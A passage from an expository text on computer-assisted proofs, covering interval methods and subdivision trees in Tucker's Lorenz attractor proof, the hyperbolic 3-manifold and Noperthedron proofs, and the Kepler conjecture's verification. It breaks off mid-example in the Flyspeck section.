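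Suppose, however, that a segment always more than doubles in length between one cut and the next. The longer piece after a cut has at least half the segment's length, so by the next cut it is longer than the whole segment was at the previous one. Following the longer piece each time gives ever longer segments, until one of them spreads over the whole interval. Because this happens to every segment, however small, the attracting set is an attractor. The program therefore had to prove that segments stretch by a factor of more than 2 between cuts.

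### Enclosing one step of the flow

Euler's method approximates a solution by moving from x to x + Δt·f(x), where f(x) is the velocity at x and Δt is a short time. Its error comes from treating the velocity as constant during the step. Tucker's program, RODES (for "Rigorous ODE Solver"), replaces the single velocity with an interval extension of f over a box large enough to contain the motion during the whole step.

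The equation x′ = −x shows how this works. Suppose that x starts somewhere in [0.5, 1] and the step lasts 0.1. Guess that x stays in [0.4, 1] throughout. On that interval the velocity lies in [−1, −0.4], so within time 0.1 no solution can fall by more than 0.1 or rise at all. The guess was therefore right: a solution would have to move faster than the velocities in [0.4, 1] allow in order to leave it early. At the end of the step, x lies in

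[0.5, 1] + 0.1 · [−1, −0.4] = [0.4, 0.96].

The true range is about [0.452, 0.905]. The enclosure is valid, but its width has grown from 0.5 to 0.56 while the true width has shrunk to 0.45. Adding two intervals always adds their widths, so more steps would widen the enclosure further, and this method could never prove that a flow contracts.

Tucker solves this by following the corners of the box separately. In the example, the solution from 0.5 stays in [0.4, 0.5], so its velocity lies in [−0.5, −0.4] and it ends in [0.45, 0.46]. By the same reasoning, the solution from 1 ends in [0.90, 0.91]. Solutions in one dimension cannot overtake one another, so every solution that starts between these two also ends between them, in [0.45, 0.91]. This interval has width 0.46, compared with 0.5 at the start, so the bounds now show the contraction.

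In two dimensions, the corners determine the extremes only if certain partial derivatives are nonzero over the rectangle. The program also encloses these derivatives. If an enclosure contains zero, the program follows a whole edge instead of the corners at its ends, which gives a somewhat looser result.

### Moving from plane to plane

RODES advances a rectangle to a nearby plane parallel to it, rather than by a fixed time, and records where the solutions pass through that plane. Each step therefore starts and ends with a flat rectangle instead of a solid box. The planes are perpendicular to the coordinate axis along which the flow is currently fastest.

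When a rectangle is moving mainly downward, the program starts a step by widening it slightly and extending it downward into a box. From the range of velocities over this box, it computes the earliest time at which any solution could reach a side wall. If the solutions might not reach the floor by then, the program raises the floor. It then divides the depth of the box by the range of vertical speeds to get an interval of arrival times, and multiplies these times by the sideways velocities to find how far the solutions can drift before reaching the floor. The program repeats the calculation from the corners, as above, and starts the next step from the smallest rectangle with sides parallel to the axes that contains the result.

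When the flow turns, a different velocity component becomes the largest, and the program switches to planes facing the new direction. It first checks that no solution can leave the connecting box through a wrong face. If the check fails, it cuts the rectangle into smaller pieces and tries again with each.

The program carries each rectangle's cone along in the same way. It encloses the partial derivatives of the flow by solving the differential equations that govern them, applies the result to the two edges of the cone, and keeps the widest cone consistent with the enclosure. It also multiplies lower bounds on how much each step stretches the vectors in the cone. If the cone has widened, vectors in its interior may have stretched less than those on its edges, so the program includes a correction that depends on the old and new angles.

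### The wrapping effect

Fitting a rectangle around the image at every step adds error, which numerical analysts call the wrapping effect. Suppose a flow turns a square by 45° at each step. The smallest upright square around the tilted one has sides √2 times as long. After eight steps the original square is back where it started, but the computed square has sides 16 times as long. In the Lorenz flow, the wrapping effect causes growth in the stretching direction to widen the bounds in the contracting directions.

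Tucker limits this error by setting a maximum width for the rectangles. Whenever a rectangle exceeds it, the program bisects every side that is too long and follows the pieces separately. For example, if the flow turns a horizontal line segment of length 1 by 45°, the smallest axis-aligned square containing it has area 1/2. If the program first cuts the segment into 100 equal pieces, it gets 100 squares along the diagonal with a total area of 1/200. The error is now comparable to the size of the pieces rather than the length of the whole segment.

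Contraction in the Lorenz flow pulls all the pieces towards the attractor, so they return to the plane as a thin strip of overlapping rectangles. As in a subdivision tree, the overlap is harmless. The program needs no advance information about where the flow stretches most, because rectangles in those places become too wide more often. Smaller pieces also tighten the bounds on the velocities, because the overestimate from the mean value form shrinks with the square of the width.

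The number of cuts is finite as long as the velocity is bounded and stays away from zero, because a rectangle can then stretch only a limited amount in one loop. Tucker adds that if the floating-point numbers were very coarse, rounding could widen the rectangles faster than the flow did. In that case, we would know that finitely many cuts were enough only if the program finished.

### Growing the trapping region

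The program described so far can enclose the return of a given rectangle. The proof also needs a region N that R maps into itself. Nobody knew N's exact shape in advance, so Tucker had the program build it.

The candidates are squares in a fixed grid on the plane x₃ = 27. Each has sides of 1/128, and the coordinates of its corners are whole numbers divided by 256, which a computer stores exactly. The program starts with one seed square, centred near (4.90, 2.84), whose cone covers the angles from 0° to 10°. It follows the seed around one loop and computes a set of overlapping rectangles that together contain every point where trajectories from the seed return to the plane. It adds any grid square that these rectangles touch and that is not already on the list of candidates, then repeats the process for each new square.

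If the program reaches the end of the list with nothing to add, the return of every square on the list lies inside the union of the listed squares, so that union is a trapping region. The argument uses only the final list, so the program did not need a good initial guess. It did need to stop, and nothing guaranteed beforehand that it would. Tucker describes the method as an algorithm whose successful execution proves the theorem.

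A new square gets its cone from the rectangle that reached it. If a later rectangle arrives with directions outside that cone, the program widens the cone and computes the square's return again, since a wider cone at the start may give a wider one at the end. Most squares receive rectangles from several others, so widening each cone only as much as necessary would have required much recomputation. The program therefore makes a new square's cone 1.5 times as wide as necessary, and at least 5° wide.

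The list stopped growing at 7,260 squares, which make up one of the region's two branches. Changing the signs of x₁ and x₂ leaves the Lorenz equations unchanged, so making the same change to these squares gives the other branch without further computation. Together, the two branches cover less than 1% of the 12-by-12 square in which Tucker plots them.

### Passing the origin

The branches cross Γ, and solutions that start near Γ come close to the origin, where the velocity is zero. Near the origin, a solution that enters a cube of half-width r at a distance d from the plane x₁ = 0 takes about (1/11.8) · ln(r/d) units of time to leave it. Each tenfold reduction in d adds about 0.2 units, so the time has no upper limit. In *The Lorenz Attractor Exists*, a four-page summary of the proof, Tucker calls the unbounded return times a serious obstruction to any numerical approach. A square that straddles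 Γ contains starting points with arbitrarily long delays, so no finite number of steps can follow them all.

RODES therefore stops when a rectangle enters the top face of a cube of half-width r = 0.1 around the origin, and a formula is used inside the cube. For the linear equations x₁′ = λ₁x₁, x₂′ = λ₂x₂, x₃′ = λ₃x₃, a solution that enters the top face at (x₁, x₂, r) leaves through a side face at height r(|x₁|/r)^0.225. The proof must still justify using this formula for the Lorenz equations, which are not linear.

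The textbook method uses a power series to change to coordinates in which the nonlinear terms vanish. Removing the term with powers n₁, n₂ and n₃ from the i-th equation requires dividing by n₁λ₁ + n₂λ₂ + n₃λ₃ − λᵢ. If this divisor is zero, the term cannot be removed, and if divisors come too close to zero, the series may not converge. Some divisor is zero at parameter values arbitrarily close to any given ones, including the classical ones. So even if full linearisation had worked at the classical values, it would not have given Tucker the robustness claimed in the theorem.

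Tucker removes only some of the terms. Those that remain contain x₁ to at least the tenth power, and x₂ and x₃ to a combined power of at least ten. Solutions passing through the cube spend most of their time close to the x₂x₃-plane or the x₁-axis, where these terms are extremely small. The true exit point in the new coordinates therefore differs from the linear formula by only on the order of 2 · 10⁻¹⁹. The high powers also limit the error in the derivatives. The remaining terms decay at nine times the rate 2.67, or about 24, which is faster than the stretching rate of 11.8, so this error gets smaller the longer a solution stays in the cube.

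The estimates behind this step are pencil-and-paper analysis that fills more than half of Tucker's thesis, according to Immler's *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (2018). But they also rely on two computations in interval arithmetic. One program checked 19,386 divisors and found the smallest to be just over 0.0112. It is so small because λ₁ − λ₂, about 34.655, nearly equals 13 times 2.667, about 34.667. A second program bounded the first 186,576 coefficients of the series, and an induction covers the infinitely many that remain.

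Tucker typed the resulting constants into RODES by hand. When a rectangle enters the cube, the program enlarges it by 0.005 in each direction to allow for the change of coordinates, applies the linear formula, and enlarges the result by about 0.0056 when it exits. The cones lose about 20% of their precision on entry and 27% on exit. This loss is acceptable because the flow near the origin squeezes the cones so strongly that they are very narrow when they arrive. If a rectangle crosses the plane x₁ = 0, the program cuts it along that plane, and the two parts leave through opposite sides of the cube.

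This part of the proof is harder to apply to other equations than the step-by-step enclosure, because someone has to redo the analysis for each fixed point. In the 2013 slides, Tucker was still unsure why the fixed point is such a problem.

### Regions that contract

In the geometric model, every application of the return map stretches the vectors in the cones. Tucker expected the same of the real equations and was surprised to find that the map shrinks them in parts of N. On the far right of the upper branch, where x₁ is above 2.82, the computed factor is as low as 0.6804. To the left of x₁ = −0.5937 on the same branch, it falls to 0.1186, so a vector there might lose almost nine-tenths of its length in one loop.

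These figures are lower bounds, and Tucker warns against reading them as facts about the flow. A more accurate computation could raise the 0.6804 close to 1, but it would hardly change the 0.1186, because at that end the attractor runs almost parallel to the direction in which the flow contracts. If ρ were slightly larger, the two directions would apparently become tangent, and the argument for a robust attractor would fail.

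The proof still works even though some vectors shrink, because orbits reach the strongly contracting ends just after passing close to the origin, where the stretching has no upper limit. By then, the vectors have grown enough to offset the contraction. To prove this, Tucker wrote a second program that adds up the stretching over many loops.

The proof uses a set F, which consists of the part of the upper branch with x₁ between −1/2 and 2, together with its mirror image. F contains the part of Γ that lies in N, so a segment can be cut only while it is in F. The program starts from the squares that orbits enter when they leave F and follows every possible route through the list until it returns to F. At each loop, it multiplies the running product by the smallest stretch of any square the orbit could be in. The initial factor is the smallest stretch among vectors arriving at the starting square,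 which is much better than a bound over all of F.

| Case | Smallest computed stretch | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| From leaving F to the first return | 2.7914 | more than 2 |
| One loop, for orbits that never leave F | 1.7526 | more than √2 ≈ 1.414 |
| One loop from any square in F | 1.06792 | more than 1 |

The longest excursion outside F took 30 loops. Rounding error is many orders of magnitude smaller than any of the margins. A factor of 2.79 over the longest possible cycle of 31 loops guarantees an average of only about 3.3% growth per loop. Tucker describes this as a very crude estimate, but it is enough to make the growth exponential.

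This second program took a couple of minutes on a very slow computer. The main computation took about 100 hours on 20 Sun workstations of various models working in parallel.

### What a reader had to trust

The PROFIL/BIAS library handled rounding within each of Tucker's programs, but not the transfer of numbers between machines. The 20 workstations exchanged results through a shared text file, and converting numbers to decimal text and back can easily lose an enclosure by moving an endpoint inward. Tucker therefore had the programs write 17 significant digits, which under the IEEE standard is enough for the receiving machine to recover exactly the same double.

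Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors, but not for mistakes in keeping track of the rectangles. If RODES bisected a wide rectangle and then lost one of the halves, every remaining enclosure would still be correct and the list of squares would close even sooner, but orbits could escape the supposed trapping region through the missing part. This is the same fault as a gap in a list of intervals. Ruling it out requires reading the code, and Immler counts about 3,800 lines of C++ in RODES and another 8,900 in PROFIL/BIAS.

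Tucker published the source code and the result file from the run used in the proof. Other runs, on fewer but faster computers, gave similar results. Rerunning the program could expose a faulty machine but not an error in the program, which would recur each time.

On the code's web page, Tucker concedes that such a large program is hard to verify for correctness, and supplies a short second program as a "sanity check". The second program fills every square with many points and follows each one back to the plane with the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which gives no error bounds. It also computes the derivatives of the return map. A user can then compare the points with the rectangles from RODES, and the derivatives with the cones and stretching factors.

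This test is good at catching large mistakes. Points that belong to a lost rectangle would land where RODES has no enclosure, and a wrong formula for the velocity would show up at once unless the short program used the same formula. But the test would miss an enclosure that is slightly too narrow, or a fault that affects only points between the samples, so Tucker claims only that the results are not inconsistent with standard numerical methods.

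Immler reports that Tucker found and fixed some bugs in the programs, citing Tucker's web page for the thesis and a survey article from 2000. Tucker had therefore probably found at least some of them before the full paper appeared in 2002. Immler does not describe the bugs and the 2002 paper does not mention them, so neither source shows whether they were in the rounding, the program's logic or the mathematical analysis, or how much of the computation they affected.

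The published theorem thus depended on a program that Tucker had already had to correct, and the main safeguards were open code and a sampling test. Tucker said in 2013 that a new proof with modern software should be quite short and fast. By then Ekola had recomputed the same type of data by separate, non-rigorous means in the thesis *A Numerical Study of the Lorenz and Lorenz-Stenflo Systems*. Immler later certified Tucker's numerical results with a formally verified solver.

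## Proofs that published their subdivision tree

Tucker's program found the trapping region and proved its properties in the same run, so anyone who doubts the result has to examine the program or run it again. In each of two other proofs, one program searched for a subdivision tree and wrote it to a file, and a second, simpler program confirmed that the tree proves the theorem. The file is a certificate in the sense used earlier.

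### Short loops in hyperbolic space

A hyperbolic 3-manifold is a three-dimensional space with constant curvature −1. Homotopy equivalence is a loose kind of sameness that allows squashing, so a solid ball is homotopy equivalent to a point. *Homotopy hyperbolic 3-manifolds are hyperbolic* (Gabai, Meyerhoff and Thurston, 2003) proved that a closed, irreducible 3-manifold has the same topology as any closed hyperbolic 3-manifold it is homotopy equivalent to.

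Gabai had already proved this for manifolds that satisfy a technical condition. The condition holds whenever the shortest closed geodesic (a loop that is as straight as possible) is surrounded by a tube of radius ln(3)/2, about 0.549, that does not intersect itself. The computer had to find every case in which such a tube might not exist.

Unrolling the manifold into ordinary hyperbolic space turns the loop into infinitely many straight lines. Let f be the motion that slides space along one of these lines by the length of the loop, and let w be a motion that carries this line to its nearest neighbour. The widest possible tube around the loop has a radius half the distance between these two lines. Six real numbers describe f and w: a distance and an angle for f, and two of each for w. The region to search is bounded because earlier results confine the loop's length to between 0.0978 and about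 1.29, and only distances between the lines up to ln 3 matter.

To rule out a point of this region, Gabai and colleagues use a *killerword*, a product of copies of f, w and their inverses. If the product moves space by a shorter distance than f does, the loop was not the shortest. If it carries the line closer than w does, the neighbour was not the nearest. Either contradiction eliminates the point, and if the same inequality holds throughout a box, it eliminates the whole box. The program must also check that the product is not the identity, which would pass the first test trivially. Killerwords of fewer than seven letters eliminate most of the region, but the proof uses words of 44 letters in a few places.

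Working with exponentials of the parameters removes the inverse hyperbolic cosine from the formulas and leaves only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, which IEEE 754 requires to be rounded correctly. Each side of the starting box is 2^(1/6) times as long as the next, so halving the longest side always gives a smaller box with the same proportions. This avoids long, thin boxes, which would give weaker bounds.

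### The tree as a list of integers

The stored tree divides the starting box into roughly 930 million smaller ones. The checking program, verify, reads it as a sequence of integers:

- 0 means "halve this box, deal with the lower half, then deal with the upper half".
- A positive number n means "eliminate this box with the condition on line n" of a separate list of about 13,000 conditions and killerwords.
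- −1 means "skip this box and report the omission".

Gabai and colleagues print a short piece of the data:

0, 0, 0, 1929, 12304, 0, 0, 7, 0, 1965, 0, 1929, 1929, 1996, −1.

The seven zeros are cuts and the other eight numbers are leaves. The sequence contains no coordinates, so verify works out each box from the cuts. A 0 always requires it to check both halves, so the data cannot leave an undetected gap.

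Condition 1929 is a killerword of 17 letters. It appears twice in a row because it narrowly fails on the parent box of those two leaves. The test requires an upper bound below 1 on a ratio that compares how far the word moves space with how far f does. The bound is 1.0002 on the parent box, but 0.9968 and 0.9990 on its two halves, so both tests succeed there. A single 1929 on the parent box would also have worked, because `verify` halves a box and tries again whenever a condition fails. The subdivision it checks is therefore larger than the stored one.

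Eleven boxes remain, forming seven small regions. No tree could eliminate them all, because one region contains the parameters of an actual manifold, Vol3, whose shortest loop has too thin a tube. Subdivision there would go on forever, as it does for an inequality that holds with equality at some point. A variant of the program called corona dealt with the other six regions by testing a weaker condition that is still sufficient for the theorem. Gabai and colleagues handled Vol3 by a direct geometric argument.

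### Rounding inside the error term

Gabai and colleagues expected interval arithmetic on individual numbers to be much too slow for this amount of data. Their program instead represents each quantity on a box as

c + c₀z₀ + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂, with an error of at most e,

where z₀, z₁ and z₂ are complex variables that range over the unit disc. Because two quantities share the same variables, the program can cancel terms that plain intervals would treat as independent. Multiplying two such expressions produces products of the variables, and the program adds a bound on these to e.

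Rounding errors go into the same e, as explicit error terms like those described earlier, which are valid only if no result underflows or overflows. The program adds them up and multiplies the total by a factor such as 1 + 3·2⁻⁵² to cover the rounding in that sum. The code never changes the rounding mode, so it avoids the compiler fault that merges two divisions meant to round in different directions.

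This approach requires a separate hand proof for every operation. Gabai and colleagues found that skipping steps in these proofs led to disaster, so they wrote each one out in full and archived most of them with the journal. They also warn that dividing zero by zero returns "not a number", which is neither greater than or equal to 2 nor less than 2. If the program's final comparison checks only that the opposite inequality is false, it will accept this meaningless result. They also had to assume the accuracy stated in the documentation for the program's √(a² + b²) function, because the function was not part of IEEE 754.

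### A faulty search and a sound check

The search for killerwords was much less orderly than the check. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Gabai and colleagues say they generated the list in "an artistic rather than systematic mathematical way". A bug reduced the search to brute force over most of the region. Other bugs made it skip parts, and people had to supply some of the difficult killerwords by hand. After bugs were found in the evaluation of words, the existing tree proved insufficient, and the group built a new one from the killerwords it already had.

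None of this weakens the proof, because verify reads only the finished tree and tests every leaf afresh. At worst, a faulty search would have produced a tree that fails verification. The first successful run took about 60 days of computing time, on 20 to 30 workstations over three or four days. A second run succeeded on eight Sun computers with a different architecture.

The journal sent the paper to two sets of referees. The second set checked the programs in detail and then reduced the precision of the arithmetic, for instance from 52 bits to 30. The program verify still succeeded without further subdivision in the many regions they tried, so rounding error was far from changing the result there. This test would not detect a wrong formula, so Gabai and colleagues also compared their results at many sample points with those of a program based on a different geometric method. They also report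 that Jones and Reid later constructed manifolds for six of the seven exceptional regions, which suggests that those regions were not artefacts of loose bounds.

The *Annals of Mathematics* received *Homotopy hyperbolic 3-manifolds are hyperbolic* in September 1996 and published it in March 2003. The journal also set up a secure archive for the data, which was between half a gigabyte and one gigabyte compressed. The preprint had encouraged readers to write their own verification programs, and with the stored tree those programs don't have to repeat the search.

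### A solid that cannot pass through itself

In the seventeenth century, Prince Rupert of the Rhine predicted that a cube could pass through a hole cut in an identical cube, and John Wallis proved it. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Shape Found That Can't Pass Through Itself* (2025), mathematicians and hobbyists have since found such holes for many other solids, including the dodecahedron and the soccer ball. A conjecture from 2017 held that every convex polyhedron has one.

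*A convex polyhedron without Rupert's property* (Steininger and Yurkevich, 2025) disproved the conjecture with a solid called the Noperthedron. Its 90 vertices come from applying 30 symmetries to three starting points.

A solid has Rupert's property if its shadow from one viewing direction can be rotated and shifted to fit strictly inside its shadow from another. The Noperthedron is symmetric about its centre, so shifting cannot help, and the search space has five dimensions, with two angles for each viewing direction and one for the rotation. Its 15-fold rotational symmetry cuts the range of one angle in each direction to a fifteenth, which reduces the space by a factor of 225. Two further symmetries each halve it.

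Steininger and Yurkevich show that a related solid has the property by giving five angles that anyone can check: 0.29, 0.29, 0.02, 2.27 and −1.02. To show that the Noperthedron lacks it, they had to exclude every combination of angles.

### Two tests for a box

The *global* test checks whether a vertex of the supposedly smaller shadow sticks out of the larger one. At the midpoint of a box, it measures how far this vertex and each vertex of the larger shadow reach in a chosen direction. To cover the rest of the box, where each angle differs from the midpoint by at most ε, the test reduces the first vertex's reach by ε times the sum of the sizes of its three partial derivatives, and by a further 9ε²/2. It adds similar allowances to the reach of the other vertices. If the first vertex still reaches farthest, the box contains no solution.

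This test fails when the two views coincide, because the shadows are then identical, no vertex sticks out, and the margin is zero. Such points form a two-dimensional family, so subdividing alone would never finish.

The *local* test covers their surroundings. It uses three vertices on the same side of the plane of projection whose shadows form a triangle around the centre. If one of two almost identical shadows fitted strictly inside the other, the shadows of all three vertices would be farther from the centre in the larger one. For each vertex, the squared distance of its shadow from the centre plus its squared height above the plane is constant, so all three heights would have to fall. But a slight tilt that lowers vertices on one side of the centre raises those on the other, so it cannot lower all three vertices of a triangle that surrounds the centre. The full theorem supplies the inequalities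 that make this argument valid on a box of a given size, and also covers pairs of views that match because of a symmetry.

Steininger and Yurkevich believe that the rhombicosidodecahedron, a classical solid with 62 faces, lacks Rupert's property too. The global test also works on this solid, but the local test cannot exclude all the nearly identical views. *A stellated tetrahedron that is probably not Rupert* (2026) proposes another candidate, also without a proof.

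### The published table

A program in the statistical language R built the tree with ordinary floating-point arithmetic in about seven hours. The tree has 585,200 inner nodes and 18,115,245 leaves. The global test eliminates 17,492,530 of the leaves, and the local test eliminates the remaining 622,715.

The tree is stored as a table of about 2.5 gigabytes, with one row per node. Each row gives the endpoints of the five intervals as whole numbers over a common denominator of 15,360,000, so a program can save and load them without rounding. A row for an inner node also records how the box splits and where its children are. A row for a leaf records the test and the choices that make it work, such as the vertex and the direction for the global test.

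A second program, written for the algebra system SageMath, checks the table. Unlike verify, it receives the coordinates of the boxes as data, so it has to check for gaps. It confirms that the first row covers the whole search space, that the children of every inner node together cover their parent, and that every child has a higher row number than its parent. Without the row-number condition, a row could be listed as its own only child. It would pass the coverage check, but the program would never reach a leaf.

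The leaf tests use exact rational arithmetic. The program replaces sines and cosines with Taylor polynomials of degree 25 and 24, and truncates the vertex coordinates to 16 decimal places. Steininger and Yurkevich proved versions of both tests with extra margins, small multiples of 10⁻¹⁰, that account for these approximations. Where √2 and √5 appear, the program uses 1.42 and 2.24, which makes the conditions stricter. One condition, that two triangles of vertices are congruent, still involves irrational numbers, and SageMath checks it exactly using algebra.

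The check takes about 30 hours, compared with seven for the search on the same computer, but the proof no longer depends on the R program or its floating-point arithmetic.

### The proof in Lean

Checking a table cannot reveal a mistake in the theorems that justify the tests, because the checker assumes those theorems are true. Steininger and Yurkevich thank David Renshaw and Jason Reed for formalising the paper in Lean and correcting several inaccuracies in its first version, none of which invalidated the result. The first Lean proof followed the paper closely. Lean's *Rupert Counterexample*, a guide to that proof, derives the theorem from the existence of a valid solution table.

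*Noperthedron* (2026), a package released on 25 November 2026 in Reservoir, Lean's public index, contains a newer proof. It describes rotations with Cayley coordinates, which are closely related to quaternions and avoid much of the trigonometry. Near the views that coincide, it replaces the local test with a change of variables called a blow-up. These changes shrink the tree to 212,601 leaves, about 1/85 as many as in the original, and its size to 3.2 megabytes.

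The work is divided as before. A floating-point Rust program finds the tree in about 15 minutes on 16 cores, and a checker written in Lean reads it. A Lean theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree for each of 15 starting boxes, the Noperthedron lacks Rupert's property. Lean's kernel runs the checker, so the proof does not depend on compiled code. Reservoir gives the total time as about five minutes on 16 cores. The better formulation of the problem saved more time than slow arithmetic inside the proof assistant added.

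The package contains Lean modules generated from the tree, but not the tree itself as a separate file. The search is deterministic, so anyone who wants the original file can reproduce it by running the search again.

### What a reader has to trust

The double bubble theorem states that the familiar pair of joined soap bubbles encloses two given volumes with the least possible area. In *Double Bubbles Minimize*, Hass and Schlafly proved the case of equal volumes with a computer. Any competing shape depends on two parameters, and their program searched the parameter space with interval methods. As *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) explains, the program showed in each case that the shape either was not a local minimum or had a larger area. The proof has no stored tree, so a reader has to examine or rerun the program to check the computation, as with Tucker's. *Proof of the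 Double Bubble Conjecture* later settled the case of arbitrary volumes without a computer, so the theorem no longer depends on that program.

With a stored tree, a reader doesn't have to trust the search that produced it, but what they still have to trust depends on the checker. For the hyperbolic manifolds, that includes the geometric reduction, the hand-proved error formulas, the C++ code, the compiler and the processor's arithmetic. A few steps also happen outside verify: discarding half of the starting box by symmetry, and confirming that later runs covered every box an earlier run omitted.

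The SageMath check doesn't depend on floating-point rounding, but it still relies on SageMath, the checking script and the paper's theorems. The Lean proof relies instead on Lean's kernel, three standard axioms and the final statement, which a person still has to read.

The kernel belongs on the list because a bug can let an invalid proof through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of 4.34.0. The current Noperthedron package builds on version 4.36.0, which came after the fix.

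## The Kepler inequalities: from refereed code to formal proof

The Kepler conjecture has two computer-assisted proofs. Twelve referees worked for years on the first and could not certify it. In the second, proof assistants checked both the text and the computations.

### Why a packing problem needs inequalities

A packing contains infinitely many balls, so a proof has to replace the conjecture with a claim about one ball and its neighbours. The obvious claim, that no ball fills more than 74.05% of its Voronoi cell (the region of space nearer to its centre than to any other), is false. In the introduction to *The Kepler Conjecture*, by Hales and Ferguson (2011), its editor, Jeffrey Lagarias, describes twelve balls arranged around a central one so that the central ball's cell is a regular dodecahedron. The ball fills about 75.5% of that cell.

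A workable claim must therefore count some of the empty space around neighbouring balls toward a crowded ball. Lagarias estimates that such a claim involves about 40 balls, or 120 coordinates, which is far too many for subdivision. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson broke the problem into smaller ones by designing a partition of space and a scoring rule, the definitions of which alone fill 49 pages.

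Many of the resulting inequalities concern a single tetrahedron whose corners are the centres of four balls. Six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron, so these inequalities have six variables. The 1998 preprint *The Kepler conjecture* also contains a few inequalities with substantially more variables, and uses linear programming to break them into six-dimensional pieces.

Lagarias notes that most of the difficulty lies in the huge space of arrangements that are not close to the best ones, where the score has to stay strictly below the optimum. This suits the interval method, since subdivision can settle strict inequalities. Close to the best arrangements, the proof uses exact analysis.

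### The 1998 interval code

In *Some algorithms arising in the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, Hales (2001) explains how the programs worked. They built every function from arithmetic operations, replacing functions such as arctangent with rational approximations of known accuracy. On each box, a program enclosed the function's second partial derivatives in intervals and used those intervals to bound the function. The rest was ordinary branch-and-bound, including the shortcut of checking only one face of a box.

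Rounding made this code laborious to write. Hales and Ferguson had to rearrange it to limit changes of rounding mode, place parentheses carefully, and guard against constants that the compiler had already rounded.

Each new function also needed its own code for its value and its first and second derivatives. The programs grew to about 40,000 lines, most of them for these Taylor approximations. Hales saw that the work was mechanical and proposed a program that would generate the code from a formula. Readers could then have checked the generator instead of 40,000 lines, but as of 2001 nobody had written it.

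The main safeguard was a second implementation. Hales and Ferguson wrote independent programs, in C and C++, and compared them to find bugs, as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. As with Tucker's second program, the comparison could not reveal a mistake in a formula that both programs used. Ferguson then spent the last three months of the project verifying many of the inequalities, according to *An overview of the Kepler conjecture*.

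### Twelve referees

Hales and Ferguson announced the proof in August 1998. It consisted of about 300 pages of text, 40,000 lines of code and three gigabytes of data, and the calculations had taken months. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth.

While the referees were working, Lagarias counted over 5,000 subproblems in the proof and judged that it appeared to be sound (*Bounds for Local Density of Sphere Packings and the Kepler Conjecture*). In 2003 the panel reported that it was "99% certain" of the proof but could not verify all of it (*Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*). The referees had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but they had no time or energy to check the rest (Cambridge University Press, *Proving the Kepler Conjecture*). The *Annals* had hoped that a complete check would build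 confidence in computer-assisted proofs, but its editor MacPherson said "We failed" (Plus, *welcome maths lab*).

The referees needed to know that the programs proved the inequalities used in the text, and rerunning the programs would not have shown this. By Hales's account, a reader had to go through all 40,000 lines of code, whereas the referees of the hyperbolic-manifold proof could concentrate on a checking program that read a stored tree.

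The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in another journal in 2006. Its editors also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but would examine how the authors had guarded against errors.

### Errors in the published proof

*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) corrected several mistakes. The most serious was a gap in the argument for the *main estimate*, a set of bounds that every potential counterexample must satisfy. Early work on a formal proof had exposed this gap.

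The argument moves the balls of a hypothetical counterexample until a graph drawn between their centres becomes biconnected, meaning that it stays connected if any single vertex is deleted. The correction proves that two balls from different parts of the graph cannot touch and block the motion before this happens. It relies on new interval calculations to rule out one case, which involves three angles around a common line. Two of the angles lie side by side within the third. The calculations show that these two are each at least 0.7 radians and that the third is less than 1.4, which is impossible.

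The errata include a constant printed as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, a definition omitted from the published version, and a lemma that relied on a bound nobody had proved. Repairing the lemma took several more computed inequalities. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* also mentions corrections to the computer code, including fixes for misprints in the lists of inequalities, and refers readers to a file on the project's website for details.

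A misprint in such a list can leave a gap in the proof even if every computation is rigorous, because the program may prove a slightly different inequality from the one the text relies on. Sean McLaughlin, a coauthor of the paper, had caught many of Hales's mistakes before the 1998 announcement. McLaughlin later rewrote the code in Standard ML, a programming language with a complete mathematical definition.

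### New inequalities for a formal proof

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003 because he was frustrated by the refereeing. The project ended on 10 August 2014, after an estimated 20 person-years of work, and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts.

The project used a revised version of the 1998 proof. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a different partition of space that made the text much shorter but required more cases and longer computations. Hales adopted it, moved the interval code to OCaml, and spent months reworking the inequalities until the programs finished in about 10 hours. He describes the final collection of inequalities as completely different from the 1998 one, although the algorithms stayed much the same.

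Almost all of the new inequalities have the form

for every x in D: f₁(x) < 0 or f₂(x) < 0 or … or fₖ(x) < 0,

where D is a box with at most six variables. One of the simplest has a single function and concerns a polynomial Δ in the squares of a tetrahedron's six edges. It states that Δ is positive whenever every edge is between 2 and 2.52 long. Since Δ equals 144 times the square of the volume, no tetrahedron with such edges can be flat.

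The word "or" lets the program work on regions that are not boxes. Suppose f is negative only in the part of D where g is at least zero. The program can then prove "f < 0 or g < 0" on all of D, because the points outside that part satisfy the second alternative. It may use different alternatives on different boxes in the subdivision. Some of the functions are not defined on all of D, but at every point at least one of them is defined and negative.

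### The second-order Taylor bound

Plain interval arithmetic could in theory prove the strict inequalities, but Hales and colleagues report that it would need an enormous number of boxes. Like the 1998 programs, Flyspeck uses a bound based on second derivatives.

For a function g of one variable on [a, b], let y be the midpoint and w half the width. Taylor's theorem states that every x in the interval satisfies

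g(x) = g(y) + g′(y)(x − y) + ½g″(ξ)(x − y)²

for some point ξ in the interval. The distance from x to y is at most w, so g(x) differs from g(y) by at most

e = |g′(y)|·w + ½M·w²,

where M is an upper bound for |g″| on the whole interval. The range of g therefore lies in [g(y) − e, g(y) + e]. The program evaluates g and g′ only at the point y, where the dependency problem does no harm. It still needs a bound on g″ over the whole interval, but the factor w² reduces the effect of any overestimate.

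Hales and colleagues illustrate this with g(x) = x − arctan x on [1, 2]. On this interval, arctan x lies between about 0.785 and 1.108. The natural extension treats the two occurrences of x as independent and gives [−0.11, 1.22], which leaves open whether g is positive. For the Taylor bound, y = 1.5 and w = 0.5, and the ingredients are:

- g(1.5) lies in [0.517, 0.518].
- g′(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x²), so g′(1.5) lies in [0.692, 0.693].
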